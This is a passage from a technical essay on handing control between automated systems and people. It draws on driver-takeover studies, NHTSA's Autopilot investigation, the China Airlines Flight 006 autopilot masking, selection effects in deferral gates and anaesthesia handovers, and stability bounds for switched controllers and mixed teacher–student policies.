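Mole and colleagues conclude that the drivers probably didn't recalibrate while the car was steering. The drivers might instead have adjusted to the false speed and then adjusted back immediately, but this is less likely because such steering errors usually take a few seconds to develop. The rides lasted only 10 to 12 seconds and the drivers' hands were off the wheel, so the result may not hold for longer rides or for people who keep hold of the wheel. If it does hold, a driver who gives up control at 30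 mph and gets it back at 45 mph will at first steer as if the car were still going 30.

### The practice that automation removes

A minute or two of driving can restore calibration but not a skill that somebody has not used for years. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about the operators of industrial plants. An operator who takes over needs manual skill to steady the process and diagnostic skill to find out what has gone wrong, and automation removes the regular work that maintains both.

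Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move a process from one level to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments, and the process moved smoothly to the new level. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine judgement of how strongly to act and when. A former expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may therefore perform like a beginner.

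The loss of manual skill also makes diagnosis harder. An expert knows roughly what an action will do and can get it right in one go, while an operator who is out of practice has to act, wait for the result and correct it. If the process then behaves oddly, it's hard to tell whether the cause is the original fault or a misjudged correction. The extra corrections also leave the operator less attention for diagnosis.

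Bainbridge adds that when a person has to take over, the process has probably already gone wrong, so the operator will need to take unusual actions. (The next section covers why the states people inherit are so often difficult.) Better automation makes taking over harder in one respect, because the longer it works without help, the less practice the operator has had when it fails.

This argument is about how skills decay, and comparing experts with beginners supports it only indirectly. To show how fast operators lose their skill, researchers would have to measure the same operators before and after a long period of monitoring. But the driving studies are consistent with the argument, since even one recent attempt made drivers faster at their second takeover.

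### Drivers who did not take over in time

In most of these driving experiments, drivers get a signal when they need to take over. A driver supervising a Level 2 system may have to notice the need without one. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined how drivers can fail to do this in its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system.

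NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses 16 crashes in which Teslas ran into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Given the takeover times above, hardly any driver could respond in time, so one reading is that the software kept control until a handoff was useless. Futurism, a news site, suggested that the finding called into question crash reports that had seemed to clear Autopilot. However, a late release does not remove a crash from the official count. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* explains that manufacturers must report a crash if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

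The other reading is based on the driver's duty to supervise, which includes braking when necessary without waiting for Autopilot to disengage. Where video was available, the crash scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds, almost three times the average takeover time. An attentive driver would have started braking well before Autopilot disengaged, so the timing of the disengagement would hardly have mattered.

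The drivers' behaviour suggests why this duty is a weak safeguard. NHTSA had detailed data from the car for 11 of the crashes. In those crashes, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although the cars recorded that all of them had their hands on the wheel. Nine of the 11 had received no alert to pay attention until the final minute before the crash, and four of those nine had received none since last switching Autopilot on. So the drivers had mostly satisfied the car's test of their attention without being ready to act.

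NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), published when the investigation closed, covers many more crashes. In 109 frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

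In 93% of these crashes, the driver had at least two seconds to react, and in 54% at least five. Investigators had data on the driver's reaction in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all.

NHTSA concluded that attentive drivers could have avoided many of these crashes, and that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep them attentive. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on the driver with a system that people could use very freely. Autopilot resisted when the driver tried to steer, and switched off its steering if the driver persisted. In the other makers' cars NHTSA tested, the driver could steer briefly and the assistance then resumed by itself. Tesla had issued a recall in December 2023 to address these concerns.

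A supervising driver can also see a hazard without knowing that he needs to act. When he sees a stopped truck ahead, he may expect the car to brake, as it has before, and wait to see whether it does. That wait could use up much of the available time in the 42 crashes where the hazard was visible for 2 to 5 seconds.

The figures cover only drivers who crashed, not those who noticed the hazard and braked in time, so they cannot show how often supervision fails. NHTSA could not establish a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla's data came mostly from crashes in which airbags or similar devices deployed, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record.

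In another 55 crashes, the driver had probably taken over without realising it. He had turned the wheel enough to switch off the automatic steering, but the cruise control kept maintaining the speed. With nobody steering, the car left its lane, and 43 of the 55 crashed within five seconds.

### How an autopilot can hide a growing problem

Watching closely helps less if the automation keeps everything looking normal. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, was cruising at about 41,000 feet when one of its outer engines lost thrust. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what followed.

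With less thrust on the right than on the left, the aircraft tended to swing and roll to the right. A pilot would correct this mainly with the rudder, which this autopilot could not use. Instead, it turned the control wheel to the left to move the control surfaces on the wings, and it could turn the wheel by at most 22.9°. This correction increased drag, so the aircraft lost more speed, and the autopilot had to turn the wheel further to keep it level.

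| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50, autopilot off | 20° left | 64° right |

Until the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft stayed almost level and its heading hardly changed. The falling airspeed was visible, but only the position of the control wheel showed how much correction the autopilot was applying to keep the aircraft level. The captain's hands were not on the wheel, and he did not regularly check it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

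The masking explains only the first part of the accident. The captain switched the autopilot off 67 seconds after it reached its limit. For most of that time, an instrument beside the airspeed indicator showed the growing bank to the right, but he was watching the airspeed. The NTSB named his distraction and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

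The captain took over to lower the nose faster and regain speed, and apparently did not know how far the aircraft had rolled. Within about four seconds, the control wheel returned to the centre, removing the autopilot's correction. Ten seconds after the takeover, the wheel was 59° to the right, the direction in which the aircraft was already rolling. The captain became disoriented and could not recover in the clouds. The aircraft rolled completely over and fell to about 9,500 feet before he stabilised it, shortly after the horizon came into view. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

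The captain had flown for 15,494 hours and had practised engine failures in a simulator, but he had never had an engine fail in flight. The airline's simulator training did not include recovery from unusual positions such as a steep bank or dive, and the major US airlines' training for similar aircraft was much the same. Despite his long experience, he therefore had little practice for the state he inherited, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

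An earlier handoff would probably have been routine. The NTSB did not regard an engine failure at cruising altitude as an emergency, and the same engine had lost thrust on two recent flights without further trouble. The training manual told pilots to correct with the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and only then to switch off the autopilot, with a firm hold on the controls.

In the notation of the first section, the sender's cost per step, $C_A(s)$, stayed close to zero until the autopilot reached its limit, while the receiver's remaining cost, $V_B(s)$, kept rising. Checking whether the aircraft was flying level would have shown only that $C_A(s)$ was low. The share of its 22.9° limit that the autopilot had used was a better sign of trouble. It was about 31% at 10:12:30 and about 87% just 40 seconds later, when the aircraft was still banking only 3° to the left.

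## Why the hardest states reach the receiver

On Flight 006, the autopilot flew the aircraft while it was nearly level, and the captain took over when it was banking at 64°. Comparing how well the two flew would be unfair because they faced different conditions. Many handoffs are designed to leave the receiver with the harder conditions in the same way.

A *gate* is the rule that decides which agent acts at each step. It may be a program or a person's judgement. Many gates pass control on when something seems wrong, for example when the sender is uncertain, another program predicts a failure, or a supervisor notices trouble. The receiver therefore gets a larger share of hard states than the task as a whole contains. This is intended, but it makes the receiver's results easy to misread.

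### One gate and 1,000 states

Suppose 100 of 1,000 states are hard and the other 900 are easy. A machine errs on 40% of the hard states and 2% of the easy ones, while a person errs on 30% of the hard states and 5% of the easy ones. The gate passes 80 hard and 45 easy states to the person, and the machine keeps the rest.

| | Errors on hard states | Errors on easy states | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
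| Machine alone, 1,000 states | 40 | 18 | 5.8% |
| Person alone, 1,000 states | 30 | 45 | 7.5% |
| Person's 125 states with the gate | 24 | 2.25 | 21.0% |
| Machine's 875 states with the gate | 8 | 17.1 | 2.9% |
| Both together with the gate | 32 | 19.35 | 5.1% |

The person errs on 21% of the 125 states that arrive, almost three times the 7.5% over all states, although his ability is the same. The handoffs still prevent between six and seven errors, because the machine would have made 32.9 errors on the same states, a rate of 26.3%. Somebody who saw only the actual error rates, where the person's is seven times the machine's, might well decide to stop the handoffs.

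If the gate instead picked 125 states at random, total error would rise to 6.0%, which is worse than the machine alone, because most of the states the person received would be easy ones that the machine handles better. The person's error rate would fall from 21% to 7.5%, so that figure alone would make the change look like a great improvement.

A receiver's raw error rate is therefore weak evidence of whether handoffs help. If the machine did better on the hard states, handoffs could do harm even with the same 21%. Judging them requires knowing how the sender would have done on the states it gave up. Ganz and colleagues measured this for coding agents by scoring each model alone on the tasks that reached a handoff. Researchers can't do the same for driving, because they can't send the same car into the same bend both with and without the driver taking over.

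### The sender's mistakes select states too

The example draws its states from a fixed pool. In a real run, the sender's earlier actions help to determine which states come up at all. Let $d_A(s)$ be how often the sender brings the run to state $s$, $g(s)$ the probability that the gate passes control there, and $e_B(s)$ the receiver's probability of an error in that state. The receiver's error rate at the moment of taking over is

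$$\frac{\sum_s d_A(s)\,g(s)\,e_B(s)}{\sum_s d_A(s)\,g(s)}.$$

Only $e_B$ describes the receiver. The sender's behaviour determines $d_A$, the gate determines $g$, and a change in either can raise the receiver's error rate.

Suppose the machine's earlier mistakes double the number of hard states from 100 to 200 in every 1,000. The gate still passes 80% of the hard states and 5% of the easy ones to the person, so he now gets 160 hard and 40 easy states. His error rate rises from 21% to 25%, and he handles 200 states instead of 125. Fewer of those states would have been hard if he had been in control earlier and had avoided the machine's mistakes.

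A sender that is very good at the early steps can also leave fewer hard states for the gate to pass on, as the reward-trained travel planner did when it gathered the information for its weaker partner.

A gate that responds to visible trouble may also act late, as happened on Flight 006. It also leaves the person with less routine practice to prepare them for the hard states.

### A learned gate in simulated traffic

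A gate can send a person the harder states without measuring uncertainty or detecting problems. In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020) trained a gate for a simulated car on a three-lane road. Each run lasted ten steps. At each step the car moved forward and could change lane, and the penalty depended on where it landed: 0 for clear road, 2 for grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for another car.

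The machine had learned to drive only in runs that started without other cars, and was close to optimal there. The "human" was also a program, which made a noisy estimate of the penalty for each of the three squares ahead and chose the lowest. The noise was large enough that the program could confuse grass with clear road, but it hardly ever confused a car with clear road. This simulated human was therefore worse than the machine on an empty road and generally better in heavy traffic.

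The gate started with no information about how either driver behaved. It learned from their actions and the results. Its objective was to minimise the total penalty for a run, which could include penalties for using the human and for each switch. In later runs it used the machine in light traffic and switched to the human as traffic increased. When human control and switching carried no penalty, it used the human more often in heavy traffic.

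The human's average costs would look bad under this arrangement. A driver who chose squares blindly would incur an average cost of 0.8 per step on a road without cars and 2.8 in heavy traffic. From the middle lane, even a driver with perfect sight would have no clear square ahead in 12.5% of heavy-traffic rows and 2.7% of rows without cars.

The human got the heavy traffic because the machine had not been trained in it. If the machine had been trained in heavy traffic and the human had been better on empty roads, the same method would have given the human the empty roads. But developers usually automate the common, predictable part of a task first, which leaves the rarer, harder part for people.

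Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assumed that switching does not change how either driver acts, but acknowledge that this is often untrue of people. Their simulated human needed no time to look around and never had to adjust to the steering. The experiment shows which states an efficient gate would assign to such a driver, but a real driver might do worse in those states after a sudden switch.

### Blind spots that both agents share

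Passing on a hard state helps only if the receiver handles it better. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, studied gates for agents that each have *blind spots*, regions where an agent makes systematic and costly errors. In terms of cost, a state $s$ is in agent $A$'s blind spot if

$$Q^*(s,A) - V^*(s) > \varepsilon.$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the lowest remaining cost any policy could achieve, $Q^*(s,A)$ is the cost if $A$ acts once and the best policy then finishes the task, and $\varepsilon$ is a chosen threshold. The left side is the damage from one action by $A$, which is also the measure of recoverability.

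In their example, a car learns to drive in a simulator that contains no ambulances, so it treats an ambulance like any other vehicle. A human recognises the ambulance but is uncomfortable among large trucks on a highway. The method first uses recordings of the human's driving to find features of the road that affect his actions but not the car's. It then looks for situations where the two would act differently:

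- If they disagree in the simulator and the human's predicted action is much worse by the car's own estimates, the method marks a human blind spot.
- If they disagree in the recordings and a feature that the car has ignored is present, it marks a blind spot of the car.

Two programs learn from these examples to predict such regions, and the gate gives control to whichever agent seems safer. The gate avoided dangerous errors in two test domains.

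This depends on the agents having different weaknesses. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the car acts optimally in the states it met in the simulator, and that at least one of the two agents uses each feature needed for safe driving. If both ignore an icy patch, they will probably act alike. The method takes agreement to mean that either may act, so it finds no blind spot. A handoff would not help in this case anyway.

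How often people and machines share weaknesses depends on the task. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) found that these weaknesses overlapped considerably when the task was to decide whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, which might be far away or camouflaged. Each photograph is a separate decision, so the receiver inherits no half-finished work, but the gate selects cases in the same way as in a mid-task handoff.

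The gate sent a picture to people when the model's score fell within a certain range. The researchers chose the range to make the combined accuracy of the model and past human volunteers as high as possible while limiting the number of pictures people had to check. Of about 150,000 test pictures, the gate sent 1,297 to people. The model was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those sent to people.

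The researchers then showed 80 of the passed-on pictures to 198 people recruited online. When participants did not see the model's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The 80 pictures were an artificial mix in which the model was right exactly half the time. If the participants' two rates held for all the passed-on pictures, where the model was right 57.7% of the time, they would have been right on about 60%, only two points better than the model. The project's individual volunteers had matched the consensus label on about 97% of all pictures. The volunteers and the participants were different people, so selection may not explain the whole drop. But the 97% is a very misleading guide to how well people will do on the pictures that a gate sends them.

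### When the receiver knows that the machine deferred

The experiment also tested what to tell people about the gate. Every participant saw 20 pictures under each of four conditions: no message, a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both messages. The model had deferred on all 80 pictures, but the participants did not know that.

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Averaged across conditions, accuracy was 60.4% with this message and 57.4% without it. Showing people the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Accuracy was therefore highest when people were told that the model had deferred but weren't shown its prediction.

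Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they thought a picture was difficult, but this remains a guess because they did not record how long participants took. The harm from showing the model's prediction is easier to explain. Compared with no message, seeing only a correct prediction improved accuracy by 5.1 points, while seeing only a wrong one reduced it by 8.7 points. People already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers than a wrong one.

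A weaker model's log may mislead a coding agent in a similar way, but hiding the whole log would also hide the sender's test results.

Bondi and colleagues do not expect their exact results to hold for other data, other uses or people with more expertise, and a later experiment with clinicians supports their caution. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some of an AI system's predictions partly protected treatment decisions from its mistakes. But when clinicians knew that the system had abstained, they made significantly more *false negative* errors, in which they missed something that was there.

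A person looking for a hidden animal may take the message as a warning to look again, while a clinician may take the same message, that the AI found nothing, as a sign that nothing is wrong. Neither experiment establishes this explanation, but both show that a person's error rate on a case can depend on what they know about why they received it. Tests on ordinary cases can therefore mislead a developer about how people will perform after a handoff, because the cases will be harder and people may judge them differently.

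### Handovers during surgery

Selection can also mislead researchers who study whether handoffs do harm. Without a good measure of difficulty, comparing tasks that had a handoff with tasks that did not makes handoffs look harmful, just as comparing the person's 21% error rate with the machine's 2.9% makes the person look worse in the first example. A researcher who could identify the hard states would see that the person did better on those, with an error rate of 30% against the machine's 40%.

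Hard cases can reach the receiver even if nobody hands them over because they are hard. Anaesthetists may hand over when their working hours end, and a long operation is more likely than a short one to still be running then. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* points out that long operations are associated with both handovers and bad outcomes. A handover may therefore appear to cause complications that the patient would have had anyway.

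In a study of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario between 2009 and 2015, a second anaesthetist took over completely in 5,941 operations and the first did not return. These operations were longer than the others, with a median of 275 minutes compared with 180, and more often urgent, at 42% compared with 27%. The outcome was whether a patient died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days.

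The researchers then weighted the patients so that the two groups were similar in age, illness, type and length of operation, and other recorded features. This removed about half the difference.

*Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022) reports a trial called HandiCAP, which dealt with selection more directly. It randomly assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients at 12 German hospitals either to have a handover during a major operation or not to have one. The trial had results on a similar 30-day outcome for 1,772 of them.

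| | Ontario, before adjustment | Ontario, after adjustment | HandiCAP trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome with handover | 43.5% | 35.9% | 30% |
| Bad outcome without handover | 29.4% | 29.1% | 33% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | 14.1 (12.8 to 15.3) | 6.8 (4.5 to 9.1) | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.9) |

The published HandiCAP percentages differ slightly from those calculated from the raw counts, which show bad outcomes in 268 of 891 patients with a handover (30.1%) and 284 of 881 without one (32.2%). With either set of percentages, the difference between the groups is small and not statistically significant.

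The trial was large enough to provide evidence against an effect as large as the one estimated in Ontario, at least for its own patients and hospitals. Its interval ends at 1.9 points, while the adjusted Ontario interval starts at 4.5. The evidence is less clear for serious complications alone, where the trial's interval (−3.6 to 4.1 points) slightly overlaps the Ontario interval (3.6 to 7.9).

A plausible reason for the disagreement is that the adjustment missed some selection. The Ontario researchers knew how long each operation took, but not when the handover happened or how the operation was going at the time. An operation planned for five hours and one that took five hours because of unexpected bleeding would have the same recorded length, although the second patient is probably in more danger.

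There are other possible reasons, because the two studies differed in more than randomisation. Melanie Meersch-Dini, who presented the trial in a talk published by Rethinking Clinical Trials, said that it did not include operations at night or at weekends, when tiredness may matter more. German hospitals also have a senior anaesthetist who supervises three or four operating rooms, so somebody who already knew the patient may have stayed involved. None of the hospitals used a standard handover procedure, but the researchers told the anaesthetists what information to pass on, so handovers in the trial may have been better than those in Ontario.

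More observational studies can't settle this if they all have the same weakness. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* followed 102,156 heart surgery patients in Ontario and found more deaths after handovers. Medicom's *Anesthesiology handover during cardiac surgery associated with increased mortality* quotes a researcher who explains that evening handovers involve very long and complicated operations, and that the replacement may already be tired. If so, the schedule pairs a hard state with a tired receiver.

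Medicom also reports that handovers were rarer among the Canadian patients (1.9%) than in a similar study in New York State (8.5%). The increase in 30-day deaths was about 50% in Ontario and 15% in New York. If hospitals hand over only in exceptional cases, those cases may be especially difficult, which would fit this pattern. But two studies are too few to rule out differences between the hospitals or in how they hand over.

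Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, combined 13 observational studies with the HandiCAP trial. For death and complications taken together, they estimate a 44% higher risk with a handover. Results from the eight studies behind this figure vary far more than chance would explain, and six have an odds ratio of about 1.1 or lower. Averaging such results would not normally give 1.44, so the estimate may rest partly on figures that do not adjust for the difficulty of the operation. Zou and colleagues say the evidence cannot establish that handovers cause the harm.

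The trial assigned patients at random to have a handover or not, so both groups had the same kind of patient. The first handover came after a median of 144 minutes, about halfway through a typical operation. Because of this timing and the random assignment, the result is an average over mostly ordinary moments. It gives little information about a handover in the middle of a crisis, or about one from an exhausted anaesthetist to a rested colleague.

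## What can be guaranteed when two controllers share a run

The HandiCAP trial measured the average effect of a handover at 12 hospitals. When equations describe both agents and the task, we can sometimes prove in advance how badly a shared run can go. A shared run can be unsafe even if each agent is safe by itself.

### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Suppose two numbers, $x$ and $y$, describe how far a machine has deviated from where it should be. At each step, either controller A or controller B acts and multiplies the pair $(x, y)$ by its matrix:

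$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Controller A halves both deviations and adds twice the old $y$ to $x$. Controller B halves both and adds twice the old $x$ to $y$. Either one alone brings both deviations to zero from any start. If A starts from $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, for example, $x$ rises to 2, stays there for one more step and then falls to 1.5, 1 and 0.625. After ten steps, both deviations are below 0.04.

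Now the two take turns, one step each. From the same start, A produces $x = 2$ and $y = 0.5$. B inherits this large $x$, feeds it into $y$, and produces $x = 1$ and $y = 4.25$. A then inherits a large $y$ and raises $x$ to 9. After ten steps, $y$ is about 1,720, because each controller keeps producing the kind of state that the other handles worst.

Longer turns help because a controller increases the deviations early in its turn and reduces them later. After $k$ steps in a row, A has multiplied the state by

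$$A^k = 0.5^k \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4k \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The harmful entry $4k$ grows steadily, but the factor in front halves at every step, so their product eventually shrinks toward zero. The table gives the long-run growth over one cycle, in which each controller has one turn. This is the largest eigenvalue of $A^kB^k$, the factor by which each cycle eventually multiplies the deviations.

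| Steps per turn | Growth per cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

Turns of four steps are still barely unstable, but turns of five are stable. Turns of varying length are also stable if each lasts at least five steps, because every such turn reduces the combined size of the deviations, $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, by at least 37%, whatever state the controller inherits.

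Two controllers that are each unstable alone can also be stable when they alternate. One controller might double the deviation $x$ and quarter the deviation $y$ at each step, while the other quarters $x$ and doubles $y$. Either one alone makes a deviation grow, but alternating them halves both deviations every two steps. Testing each controller alone therefore cannot show whether a shared run is safe.

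### Minimum holding times

Control engineers call this arrangement a *switched system*, and the minimum length of a turn a *dwell time*. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that turns only need to be long enough on average. They count the switches $N(t_0,t)$ between times $t_0$ and $t$ and require

$$N(t_0,t) \le N_0 + \frac{t-t_0}{\tau_D},$$

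where $\tau_D$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$ allows for an occasional burst of quick switches. For stable linear controllers, a large enough $\tau_D$ makes the deviations shrink exponentially for any $N_0$, provided the controllers are all stable by some common margin.

Each controller has its own measure of the size of the deviations, which falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda_0 t}$ while that controller acts. At a switch, the new controller's measure may be larger than the old one's by up to a fixed factor $\mu$. After $N$ switches in time $t$, the measure is therefore at most $\mu^N e^{-2\lambda_0 t}$ times its starting value. It shrinks in the long run if the average time between switches is longer than $\ln\mu/(2\lambda_0)$.

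The average turn length alone does not determine whether a schedule is stable. In the matrix example, repeating turns of one, five and five steps shrinks the deviations by at least 17% every three turns. These turns average only 3.7 steps, yet regular turns of four steps are unstable. Della Rossa and Tanwani's *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2025) gives a counterexample showing that a minimum length that is safe when every turn meets it can be unsafe when only the average does.

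A fixed minimum time between switches also has a serious drawback. Hespanha and Morse warn that in a nonlinear system, the state may grow without limit before the wrong controller's minimum time is up. For example, a car leaving its lane could hit the guardrail before the driver was allowed to steer.

Their alternative is *hysteresis*, a rule that switches only for a clear improvement. In their system, a supervisor scores several controllers by how badly the model behind each one has recently predicted the machine's behaviour. It replaces the current controller when that controller's score is at least $1+h$ times the lowest score. With $m$ controllers, this guarantees an average dwell time of

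$$\tau_D = \frac{\ln(1+h)}{2\lambda m},$$

where $\lambda$ determines how quickly old prediction errors fade from the scores. Raising $h$ from 0.1 to 1 makes the guaranteed average about seven times as long, but a poor controller can then stay in charge for longer. Hespanha and Morse proved that all the signals stay bounded, even with measurement noise and outside disturbances, if $\lambda/\ln(1+h)$ is small enough.

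Nobody has such equations for a driver or a language model, so nobody can calculate a safe dwell time for either. The theorems below assume much less about the agents, so their guarantees are weaker.

### How far the states of a mixed run drift

A *mixed policy* is the behaviour that results when a gate divides the steps of one run between two agents. Mixed policies are common in training, where a *student* learns to act while a *teacher* stands by to take over. The student will later act alone, so it matters whether the states in the mixed runs resemble those it will reach by itself.

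Ross and colleagues proved a bound for the simplest gate, a biased coin, as part of their analysis of DAgger. At each of $T$ steps, the teacher acts with probability $p$ and the student otherwise. Let $d_{\text{mix}}$ and $d_{\text{stud}}$ be the state distributions of the mixed policy and of the student alone, averaged over the run. The distance between them is the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference in frequency. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no state in common. Then

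$$\lVert d_{\text{mix}} - d_{\text{stud}} \rVert_1 \le 2\left[1-(1-p)^T\right] \le 2Tp.$$

With probability $(1-p)^T$, the teacher never acts, and the run is like one of the student's own. The bound is weak because the proof assumes the worst case for all other runs, in which they share no states with the student's. In a run of 100 steps with $p = 0.001$, the distance is at most 0.19. With $p = 0.01$, the middle expression gives 1.27 and the simpler $2Tp$ gives 2, a limit that holds for any two distributions.

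Most gates choose who acts based on the state, not at random. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) covers such gates. Let $g(s)$ be 1 if the teacher acts in state $s$ and 0 if the student does. Let $D(s)$ be the disagreement between them, defined as the sum over all actions of the absolute difference between the two policies' probabilities for each action. This sum also lies between 0 and 2.

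The theorem uses a *discount factor* $\gamma$ below 1, which gives a cost $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which acts as an effective horizon. The state distributions weight the steps in the same way, rescaled to add up to 1. Xue and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 is

$$\lVert d_{\text{mix}} - d_{\text{stud}} \rVert_1 \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{mix}}}\left[g(s)D(s)\right] = \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{mix}}}\left[D(s)\right].$$

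Here $\beta = \mathbb{E}[g(s)D(s)]/\mathbb{E}[D(s)]$ is the *weighted intervention rate*, the share of total disagreement that falls on the teacher's steps. Each of the teacher's steps adds to the bound in proportion to how differently the student would have acted, while the student's steps add nothing because the mixed policy does what the student would do there.

This bound can also easily be uninformative. Xue and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ in their experiments and set the gate so that the teacher took less than 5% of the steps. If the teacher takes 5% of the steps and the student disagrees completely on them, the bound is $99 \times 0.05 \times 2 = 9.9$, although the distance cannot exceed 2. The bound drops below 2 only if the average disagreement on those steps is less than about 0.4. Still, it gives a reason for the teacher to step in rarely, and Xue and colleagues penalise the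 student for the step before each intervention.

### A gate that compares costs

Similar states do not guarantee a low cost, so Xue and colleagues also compare the mixed policy's results with the teacher's. Their bounds are on rewards and are rewritten here in terms of costs.

Let $V_{\text{teach}}(s)$ be the teacher's remaining cost, and $Q_{\text{teach}}(s,\text{stud})$ the expected cost if the student acts once in $s$ and the teacher does the rest. The gate lets the teacher act if

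$$Q_{\text{teach}}(s,\text{stud}) - V_{\text{teach}}(s) > \varepsilon.$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ is thus the largest expected damage from a single student step that the gate allows. The guarantee follows from the performance difference lemma in the first section, with the mixed policy as the sender and the teacher as the receiver. Each term is an average over the states that the mixed policy reaches at step $t$:

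$$J_{\text{mix}} - J_{\text{teach}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{mix}}^t}\left[Q_{\text{teach}}(s,\text{mix}) - V_{\text{teach}}(s)\right].$$

If the teacher acts at step $t$, the term is zero, because the teacher's action followed by the teacher's remaining actions is simply the teacher's policy. If the student acts, the gate has ensured that the term is at most $\varepsilon$. The mixed policy therefore costs at most $\varepsilon$ more than the teacher for each step that the student takes. With discounting, this becomes

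$$J_{\text{mix}} \le J_{\text{teach}} + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \rho = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{mix}}}[g(s)],$$

where $\rho$ is the plain intervention rate, the discounted share of steps that the teacher takes.

Xue and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 uses the weighted rate $\beta$ in place of $\rho$. The derivation does not support this, since it counts the student's steps without accounting for how much the agents disagree. A small example shows that the weighted version can be false. Suppose that at every step, one action has a cost of 10 and another has a cost of 0. The teacher always takes the zero-cost action. The student always takes the other action in a random 10% of the steps, and takes it with probability 0.1 in the remaining 90%. The agents' actions do not affect what comes next.

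With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the gate gives the teacher the 10% of steps where the student would lose 10. The student keeps the rest, on which it loses exactly 1 on average. The mixed policy then costs $0.9 \times 1$ per step, or 90 in total, compared with 0 for the teacher and 190 for the student alone. The plain rate is 0.1, and its bound is also 90. The weighted rate is

$$\beta = \frac{0.1 \times 2}{0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.53,$$

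which would limit the extra cost to about 47, only half of what it actually is. When Xue and colleagues restate the theorem in their appendix, they leave the rate out altogether. That version gives 100 here and is correct.

### A gate that compares actions

Another kind of gate lets the teacher act whenever the student would do something different. In Xue and colleagues' version, the teacher takes over if the average log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's actions is below a threshold $\ell$. With a finite set of actions, log-probabilities are never positive, so $\ell$ must be negative or the teacher would always act. If each step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$, the argument leads to

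$$\left|J_{\text{mix}} - J_{\text{teach}}\right| \le \frac{\sqrt2\,(1-\rho)\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{-\ell-H},$$

where $H$ is the teacher's average *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, over the states in which the student acts. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which turns a limit on log-probabilities into a limit on the disagreement $D(s)$. The two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arise in the same way as the two factors of $T$ in the quadratic bound for a single learner.

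This formula differs from the printed Theorem 3.3 in three ways:

- The printed line puts the teacher's own return between the two limits, where the mixed policy's return should be. This is a misprint, and the last line of the proof has the right term.
- The entropy has the wrong sign in the proof. With finitely many actions, the mistake only loosens the bound, but it reverses the researchers' remark that a less predictable teacher allows a larger gap.
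- The weighted rate appears again where the plain one belongs. The threshold limits disagreement only in states where the student acts, whereas the proof applies that limit everywhere.

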